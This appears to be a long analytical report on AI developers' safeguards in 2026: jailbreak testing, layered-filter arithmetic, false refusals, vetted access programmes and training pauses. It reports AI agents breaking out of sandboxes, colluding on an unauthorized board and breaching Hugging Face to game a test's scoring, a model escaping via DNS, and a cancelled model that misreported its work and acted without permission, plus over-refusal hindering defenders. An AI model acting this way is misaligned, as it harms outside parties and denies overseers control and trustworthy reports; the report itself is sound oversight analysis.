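The improvement did not carry over fully to the next release. In November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), early tests showed that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by making both models refuse more high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi considers this only a partial fix. Under the 2025 framework, most releases are expected to reuse existing safeguards with little new testing. This episode suggests a company should at least repeat the old tests for every release, as OpenAI evidently did here.

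### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has broken the safeguards of every system it has examined. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts on 22 unnamed models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a success rate of about 3%.

Jailbreaking has become harder, though. AISI's first trends report, covered in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, found that the time its experts needed to discover a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models.

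Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. Digital Today reports that this took about six hours. A skilled criminal group could easily spend that long. OpenAI says it significantly improved its classifiers for GPT-5.6, including against universal jailbreaks found by automated attacks.

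AISI has published results for newer models, but it tested them with the cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI replied that AISI had used a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

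That reply is fair, but the test shows only how much now depends on those safeguards, not how well they work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in another test without classifiers, but that is a problem with the model's conduct, not its users'. OpenAI's safety overview reports that outsiders also tried to jailbreak Astra, but gives no figures for how long they took or how often they succeeded.

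Under a continuing arrangement with OpenAI, AISI began attacking the company's biological safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI says the work isn't tied to any single launch. Continued testing makes sense because attackers also keep working after a launch.

### Two layers and 200 attempts

The 91.5% figure is for one layer. To illustrate what a second layer could add, suppose that a filter stops 95% of the harmful requests that get past Astra's refusals.

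The model fails to refuse 8.5% of attempts, and the filter misses 5% of those, so about 0.4% of all attempts succeed (0.085 × 0.05 = 0.00425). With refusals alone, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

But an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.00425)^*n*. After 200 attempts, this chance is about 57%. The last column of the table shows the results if the filter stops only half of the requests that reach it.

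| Attempts | Filter stops 95% | Filter stops 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 10 | 4% | 35% |
| 20 | 8% | 58% |
| 200 | 57% | over 99.9% |

Detection and bans matter because they limit the number of attempts. Someone who makes 200 attempts with these two layers in place will leave a record of about 199 failures. If the company closes an account after ten failures, each account gives the attacker only a 4% chance of success, and making all 200 attempts requires 20 accounts. Identity checks make each new account harder to get. But the company can't ban people after a single blocked request, because honest users trigger the filters too.

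The assumption that the layers fail independently is doubtful. A harmful request that gets past the model is disguised, and the same disguise may well get it past the filter. A filter that stops 95% of ordinary harmful requests might then stop only half of those that get past the model, as in the last column. The attacker would need 20 attempts instead of 200 for the same chance of success.

Cunningham and colleagues found that, on a set of real jailbreak attempts, the scores of two separate classifiers were more similar to each other than to the probe's. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This suggests that a developer gains more from a second layer that works differently from the first than from one that works the same way. The comparison covered only the filters, so it doesn't show how often a filter and the model's own refusals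 fail together.

The attempts aren't independent either, because once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, the next attempt will probably succeed too. The attacker can also share the method. Developers try to limit the damage by fixing jailbreaks quickly. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock for this, and it retests new models against the jailbreaks it knows about.

A novice with a long project also needs repeated success. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of many steps, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, matching their most successful participant. If these chances were independent, someone who needed detailed answers at all of ten steps would have a 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, chance of getting them. But a universal jailbreak would raise the odds at every step at once, so these chances aren't independent either.

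### What false refusals cost

A developer can make a model safer by having it refuse more requests, but some of the people it refuses will have good reasons for asking. These false refusals are easy to overlook because they are rare in ordinary traffic. In Anthropic's latest test, refusals made up 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000, and some of those were correct.

Sharma and colleagues noticed more false refusals on chemistry questions than on other topics, so the average increase of 0.38 percentage points understates the effect on people who ask about chemistry. In an extreme case, if 1% of conversations were about chemistry and all the extra refusals fell there, more than a third of chemistry conversations would be affected. A chemist might then give up on the model, even though most customers would never notice a change.

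OpenAI's biology tests give a rough idea of how the safeguards affect scientists. In one, researchers with doctorates described procedures from their own laboratories, introduced a realistic mistake and asked what had gone wrong. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment counts every refusal as correct, Astra declined to answer about 15% of the questions. OpenAI uses the test because knowing how to fix a failed experiment could help someone make a weapon, but working biologists also need to fix failed experiments all the time.

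OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests on sensitive topics than its predecessors. But before the launch, the company warned that its safeguards would cause more friction for security defenders than it ultimately wanted. The safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6.2's stricter refusals limit some legitimate vulnerability research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks.

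Safeguards that hinder defenders more than attackers could make people less safe. After the AISI test of GPT-6.2 Astra, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to find and fix flaws in their connected systems within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Defenders will find that harder if their model keeps stopping, while attackers may have a jailbreak or use another company's model.

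Developers can reduce this problem by applying stricter refusals to suspicious accounts and giving wider access to defenders they have vetted. This helps people who can prove who they are, which may be harder for independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software.

### How much is enough

The framework doesn't quantify "sufficiently minimize". It doesn't state how long an expert team should need to find a jailbreak, what share of attacks may succeed, or how much remaining risk is too much.

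*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that safeguards that sufficiently minimize a risk are enough by definition, whatever the model can do. It also objects to some of the evidence OpenAI might use, such as how often people jailbroke earlier models. That record would be weak evidence of whether one sophisticated team could jailbreak the new model repeatedly. It is useful mainly for assessing harms that become severe only when many groups commit them.

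The same critic thought in 2025 that misuse was a fairly low-stakes problem for models that the developer runs itself, because small abuses would probably be discovered before large ones and the developer could then withdraw the model. This argument for a relaxed standard seems weaker now that one successful request might produce an exploit for a widely used browser.

There are decent reasons to leave room for judgement. OpenAI calls its list of safeguards and tests illustrative because many of the techniques still need research. A fixed test can also become outdated, since a company can train its next model on the known jailbreaks until it passes. Testers, too, may aim for a high score instead of a realistic attack. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, the most successful participants mostly exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that scored points but were not much use to a weapon-maker.

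The people who set a number would also have to agree on how to measure it. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected that AISI and its American counterpart use different methods. The right number for one safeguard also depends on the others, since a company that detects misuse very well can tolerate a weaker filter.

These are good reasons not to rely on a single number, but they don't justify publishing no numbers. The framework already includes suitable measures, such as how much attackers achieve with given resources and how long it takes to patch a jailbreak. OpenAI is also supposed to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard under the framework. If it follows this procedure, it already has thresholds and could publish at least some of them before it runs the tests. For example, it could promise not to release a Critical model if five experts with automated tools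 find a universal jailbreak within 200 hours. The advisory group could still reject a model that met this minimum.

OpenAI's framework sets no minimum level of jailbreak resistance below which the company must withhold a model, so outsiders can't tell whether a model's safeguards pass or fail. AISI needed about six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, and the framework doesn't specify whether that is acceptable. When GPT-6.2 turned out to be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor, OpenAI tightened the refusals and released it.

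A published minimum for robustness should come with a limit on false refusals. Otherwise a company could meet almost any target by refusing too much, as Anthropic's prototype did when it refused 44% of its traffic.

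## Deployment restrictions: who gets access, in what form, or not at all

A developer that knows who its users are can answer the same request differently for a security researcher and an attacker. It can also offer the model only to people it trusts, or withhold it from outside users entirely.

### From a withheld model to a public download

Release is a matter of degree, and the developer gives up some control at each step.

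| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Nobody, apart from safety testers | Everything, if the weights are secure |
| Internal use only | The developer's staff and systems | Access, isolation, monitoring and the ability to shut the model down |
| A few vetted partners | Customers the developer has chosen | Choice of customers, remaining filters, monitoring, withdrawal of access |
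| Verified users | Anyone who passes the checks | The same controls, with less knowledge of each user |
| General public, through a service | Anyone with an account | Refusals, filters, monitoring, bans and repairs |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Almost nothing beyond the terms of the licence |

The biggest change comes at the last step, because until then the model runs on servers that the developer or its partners control. The developer can therefore fix a weak filter overnight or take the model offline. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated one of the models behind the Hugging Face breach.

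One model can be offered at several levels of access at once. In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organizations and planned to offer it to paying subscribers within days, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. The ordinary version refuses advanced security work, such as writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but a small group of testers could use the same model for that work.

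### How trusted access works

In a trusted-access programme, the developer checks who a customer is and then relaxes some safeguards for that customer. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning such a programme for security work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by the following summer many defenders were running into frequent refusals from all the leading models. On 10 August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue was for most defenders, who review code, analyse malware or respond to break-ins. It gave them a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters around it. Daybreak Red offered models that OpenAI had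 trained specifically for security research and trained to refuse less.

OpenAI compared the tiers on a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login.

| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

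The test measures whether a model complies but doesn't check that its exploit works. Blue made almost no difference for these requests, because OpenAI had removed the filters but the model's own refusals remained. Blue may help far more with everyday defensive work, which the test doesn't cover.

Individual applicants need a paid plan, extra account protection and at least one physical security key, according to OpenAI's help pages. They must then prove their identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that this involves government identification, customer checks like those banks use, and signals such as the condition of their device. OpenAI doesn't accept anyone under 18, and it doesn't offer the programme in every country.

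Organizations go through a separate process, set out in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. An outside company, Persona, verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides whether the business is suitable. Red requires separate approval and single sign-on, which lets an employer manage its staff's logins centrally.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and requests that don't use it get the standard safeguards. This makes it less likely that one approved team will accidentally open the model to a whole company.

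Identity checks confirm who a customer is but reveal little about what that customer intends, so a criminal with a real passport and no record might pass. OpenAI therefore also requires customers to attest that their work is legitimate, restricts them to systems they own or have permission to test, and monitors what they do.

Monitoring conflicts with some customers' wish for confidentiality. Businesses can ask for "Zero Data Retention", under which OpenAI doesn't keep their requests. For GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, OpenAI generally requires customers with Zero Data Retention to also use a system called Private Safety Processing.

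OpenAI can withdraw access without closing the account. A member who removes the security key can lose Daybreak approval but keep ordinary ChatGPT.

OpenAI admits that a technical problem in its verification also led it to remove access from some individual Blue users, who had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. In a forum thread titled *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user complained of losing access without explanation a day after receiving it. Support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Keeping some details of the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but it also gives honest researchers little basis for an appeal.

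### Astra's testers and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI restricted Astra more tightly than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1 September 2026, it said that only a small group of "alpha testers" would get Astra's advanced cyber functions at first, followed by Daybreak Blue users. According to Forlini, the testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations.

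The expansion to Blue took longer than one might have expected from the September announcement. After GPT-6.2 came out in November, OpenAI's help pages still listed Astra with standard safeguards under Blue. Only Red customers could get reduced refusals on Astra or either GPT-6.2 model. Blue users who wanted fewer refusals could choose two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI seems to have been cautious, which somewhat disadvantaged the defenders it had promised to help.

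On 5 November OpenAI gave a few Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with additional security training. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that the model can find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope a researcher has set. CNA reports that OpenAI planned to offer it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks.

OpenAI's framework allows three ways to argue that misuse is under control: robust refusals, trust in the customers, and monitoring. Refusals help least for a model that is supposed to write exploits, so the argument has to depend mostly on the other two. That is a good reason to start with very few customers. If each approved user had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dishonest or losing control of the account, the chance of at least one such case would be about 3% with 30 users and about 95% with 3,000.

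Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) lists some remaining protections, including safeguards against stolen credentials, blocks on high-risk requests, and monitoring for actions that go beyond the user's authorization. By default, API requests must come from a network address the customer has registered, so a stolen key alone shouldn't be enough to gain access. This addresses the weakness that let contractors use Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, for about two weeks in April.

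The other danger is that GPT-6 Cyber might attack something an honest customer didn't ask it to. OpenAI tested for this by giving the model a target to exploit while leaving an out-of-scope service within reach. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, GPT-6 Cyber went out of scope in 0.07% of runs without special safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and in no runs with them.

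That is a large improvement, though it comes from OpenAI's own test. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the model's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. If the simulation resembled the test, the result is weaker evidence about how the model would behave in unfamiliar situations.

OpenAI also advises customers to run the model in a sandbox, but a sandbox alone may not contain it. In OpenAI's controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to break out of isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. OpenAI patched its own systems and reported problems to the software's makers, but other sandboxes may have flaws too.

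### One model under two names at Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its Glasswing programme offers vetted security users abilities that its public models might block.

With the next generation, Anthropic sold access to the same weights under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and the less filtered Claude Mythos 5 for invited customers. The public therefore gets most of the benefit of Anthropic's best model, and the company doesn't have to train a weaker one for general release.

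The disadvantage is that only the filters separate Fable from Mythos. A customer who gets around Fable's cyber filters has effectively obtained Mythos's cyber capabilities without an invitation. Withholding Mythos Preview gave better protection against this, because the public had no version of it to jailbreak.

OpenAI uses both approaches. It offers Astra with different safeguards to different customers, much as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. But GPT-6 Cyber has had extra training, and OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. Someone who jailbreaks the public version of Astra would still lack that additional skill. It is unclear how much this matters, since OpenAI already considers Astra Critical.

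### The release OpenAI cancelled

Vetting customers does little good if the model misbehaves with honest ones. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal tests.

GPT-6.1 Astra had two main faults. It did not always tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done, and was more deceptive in this way than GPT-6 Astra. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

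The model had also improved by becoming less "lazy", or less likely to give up when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. The two are plausibly connected, because a model that has learned to finish a task no matter what may try to work around a missing permission as it would any other obstacle.

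A capability threshold doesn't explain the decision, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, although it was already at the highest level for cybersecurity. The model's alignment had worsened, and neither tighter filters on customers' requests nor better identity checks would have solved that problem.

It is less clear whether a safety baseline led to the cancellation, because OpenAI hasn't published the rate of deception or unauthorized action above which it would cancel a release. thezvi, who praised the decision, notes that chief executive Sam Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, saying the company wasn't shipping the model because it wouldn't have been good for users. On that account, the cancellation was partly an ordinary judgement about quality. Dishonesty about completed work is a product defect as well as a safety problem, so OpenAI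 had a commercial reason to care about it.

The cancellation still set OpenAI back, and thezvi thought it left Anthropic in a strong position with its latest model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to find the cause of the problems and continue training from the same base model, this time rewarding the right behaviour. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI has therefore shown that it will skip a version for alignment reasons, though giving up a model for a year would be a harder test.

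### When the weights are public

Publishing the weights ends the developer's power to restrict a model, just as a theft would. If somebody finds a dangerous use a year later, the developer can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one.

In July 2025, Altman wrote that he was delaying OpenAI's planned open model because the company could not take it back once it was released, Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reports.

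The next month OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Before doing so, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, then to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks. For biology, they used problems relevant to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they used competition exercises that involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

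The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High in both areas. In biology, the altered model was perhaps slightly ahead of existing open models, but OpenAI concluded that publishing it would not greatly add to what attackers could already do.

Like any attempt at elicitation, this test gave only a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Other people can keep working on the same weights for years, with better training methods and tools than OpenAI had in 2025. The comparison with other open models can also hide a large total increase in danger if every developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last one.

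OpenAI's framework would make it very hard to publish the weights of a model rated High or above in biology or cybersecurity. All three ways to argue that misuse is under control fail once the weights are public, just as they would fail after a theft. The main argument left is the one OpenAI made for gpt-oss, that the model isn't dangerous enough to rule out release even after hostile training, and nobody could make that argument for Astra.

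There is a strong case for publishing the weights of less dangerous models. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential data to anyone. Researchers can examine the weights directly, and users in countries without Daybreak don't need OpenAI's approval. The developer also can't withdraw the model once it is published.

While responding to the attack by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models, which refused. Forlini reports that it then turned to an open Chinese model. A trusted-access programme might have prevented this if Hugging Face had already been a member, but a company under attack can't wait for someone to process an application.

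### Whether vetting favours large firms

The companies that can most easily get access to restricted models tend to be large. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and the big accounting firms among the company's partners, along with smaller specialists such as SpecterOps. Partners can use the models in their products and services, but their customers don't get direct access.

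There are sensible reasons for this. A large security company has a reputation to lose, lawyers who can sign the agreements, and staff who can review what the model does. OpenAI can supervise 20 such partners much more closely than thousands of individuals. It can also help organizations that have no security team by working through these partners.

The arrangement can still give those partners an advantage over smaller competitors. Ordinary Daybreak approval covers only an organization's internal security work, so a three-person company that tests other businesses' networks would have to be admitted to the partner programme before it could use Daybreak for clients. OpenAI also has a financial interest in the arrangement, since its trusted partners may be some of its best customers, and Forlini reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue.

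Individuals can apply too, and thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. A security key and a paid plan aren't serious obstacles for someone with a passport and some money. The gap between the tiers matters more, because a volunteer with only Blue access may be unable to use Astra for the work that most needs it.

OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidize access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. This should help with cost, but a small water company may also have no one who can fix the flaws a model finds. The system would be fairer if OpenAI published how many applicants of each kind it accepts, how long they wait and how often it reverses a mistaken decision, and those figures would reveal little to an attacker.

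### How much time restriction buys

If an open model with the same abilities appears six months after a restricted one, the restriction has delayed misuse by about six months, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders do with it.

OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the search cost $1.2 million, which works out to about $1,270 per flaw. Once attackers have a comparable model, they can presumably search at a similar price, so it helps a lot if defenders find the flaws first.

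After a flaw is found, the software's owner still has to patch it and users have to install the fix. The Vanguard USA's account suggests the owners had patched everything by the time of the announcement, but other reports are more cautious. Help Net Security says Mozilla had released fixes for "many" of the 81 Firefox flaws, and CNA reports that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical Linux findings, along with proposed patches.

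How fast defenders fix flaws matters as much as the length of their lead. If they fixed 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month, 53% would still be open after six months and 28% after a year. At 30% a month, only 12% would remain after six months.

Restrictions can also do harm during the delay. The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers complain the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. This is plausible even if the open models are considerably weaker, because GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test under Blue. For the other 98%, a mediocre model that answers is more useful.

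The complaint supports giving more defenders access to Red, but not giving everyone Astra's full abilities, because that would also give attackers a much better model before defenders had used their lead.

A delay is harder to use in biology, because the human body can't be patched like software and it may take years to develop vaccines, improve ventilation or introduce better screening of DNA orders. A six-month delay is still worth having if it prevents an attack in that time. But once someone publishes an open model that can help a novice make a weapon, deployment restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic can do little to prevent that model's misuse.

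## Development restrictions: when training must stop

A model that a company withholds from the public can still do harm, because the company continues to train it, test it and use it for its own work. Development restrictions limit those activities. OpenAI wrote its first such rule in 2023. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI first paused development for safety reasons in the summer of 2026.

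### Why restrict a model that nobody outside can use

One reason to stop training is the risk that the model will be stolen. A company that expects to have a very dangerous model in three months can still delay it until its security is good enough, but it loses that option once the model is trained.

Internal use is another source of risk. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology site, once a model leaves the research stage at OpenAI, employees can give it more access to the internet, their Slack messages, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. A customer who misuses the same model doesn't start with any of that access.

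An internal model could also be dangerous while working as intended. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI worries that a model with Critical self-improvement capability would speed up AI research so much that the company's current oversight could no longer identify and control new risks. This could happen even if OpenAI never released the model.

OpenAI has treated reinforcement learning (RL) runs as some of its riskiest work. In these runs, a model attempts many tasks, often with tools and the ability to run code, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high reward. Models sometimes find ways to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. If that involves bypassing a security control, training may strengthen that behavior too.

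OpenAI described a mild example in July 2026. Its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but a new model built for long tasks often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside it. In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to post them to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The results were about training a small language model quickly, so little harm was likely.

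### What the stopping rules require

OpenAI's two rules differ in what triggers them and in what the company has to do before it can continue.

| | 2023 rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches Critical before safeguards, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | A model reaches Critical capability |
| What must stop | Further development, if the risk with safeguards is still Critical | All "further development" |
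| Exemption | Work that makes the model safer | None stated |
| What allows development to continue | Safeguards that bring the risk down to High or lower, and dependable evidence that the model won't start Critical-level tasks unless told to | A specified Critical standard, then safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development |

The 2025 rule requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The rules for biology and self-improvement are almost identical.

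This is stricter than the 2023 rule in one respect, because OpenAI has to halt even if its existing safeguards are very good. Without an exemption for safety work, a literal reading would also stop researchers from training the model to behave better, which can hardly have been intended.

In another respect, the 2025 rule is weaker. The 2023 rule required safeguards that worked well enough to lower the risk, while the 2025 rule ends the halt once OpenAI has specified a standard, which it could do long before meeting that standard. But the framework also requires sufficient safeguards during the development of any Critical model, so OpenAI can't write a standard and then ignore it.

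The 2025 framework contained no Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It did not promise to do so, but readers could reasonably assume that the update would include the missing standard.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also includes conditions for halting development, according to METR's December 2025 comparison. Its Critical Capability Levels are closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to OpenAI's Critical threshold, so a halt tied to those levels could begin with a less capable model.

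### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill with ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the break-in to between 11 and 13 July 2026. Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that the agents ran on the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed model still in development.

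OpenAI ran the test in an environment that was meant to have no internet access, and some of the tasks were deliberately impossible. The agents found several flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure and used them to get online. They then worked out that Hugging Face's servers might hold data that would help with the test, and broke in. They gained access to a limited set of data and several accounts.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, and less to steal the answers. Either way, they were seeking a better score by means the test's designers had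 not allowed, much like reward hacking in training.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to a test on its own computers, which it did on 20 July. It shut down the container service it used for training (containers are isolated packages in which programs run), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

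OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using for customers at the time of the attack and concluded that they would have prevented it. If that is right, the company had adequate protection available but wasn't using it in its own research.

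The rule for Critical models would not have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity. For a High model, the 2025 framework requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". Whether a test with 1,200 agents counts as deployment is debatable. OpenAI has not disclosed the other model's rating, but it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, and Astra was not involved.

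### What OpenAI stopped in August

OpenAI had already interrupted a good deal of research because of the attack when it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It then also paused any Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration that the release would be late.

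On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It gave no start or end date, but later said the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, so the pause must have fallen between the second half of July and 18 August.

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. But in a September post, it tied the pause to the incident. It presented the pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop work it can't make safe enough, and added that the pause "did not halt all research".

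OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. Meanwhile, it trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

These pauses had conditions for ending but no fixed length. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that researchers could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This is better than restarting on a preset date, as long as the requirements cover the ways a model might escape.

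### The escape of 20 September

They did not cover all of them. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training gained limited internet access by exploiting a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*.

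The queries were harmless, but OpenAI was slow to stop them. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and somebody stopped it by hand more than two hours later. In August OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

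OpenAI paused training, testing and other use of its most capable models where these involved tools. It said it would never resume training the model that had escaped. It restarted RL training and internal use on 1 October, which it described as 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. ITHome's account of OpenAI's 18 November post gives the same length. This implies that the pause began on the day of the escape, although OpenAI did not announce it until 25 September.

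Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, wondered whether OpenAI would look for the root cause or make a quick fix and resume training. OpenAI looked beyond the DNS error and had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it restarted training.

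It is a good sign that the company found the flaws itself, but they had remained after the work of July and August. Eleven days is also a short time to find and repair such flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found several other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

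### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The company was nevertheless confident in August that it didn't need a pause like OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. However, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. (An RL environment is a set of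 tasks together with the tools and systems a model uses to attempt them.)

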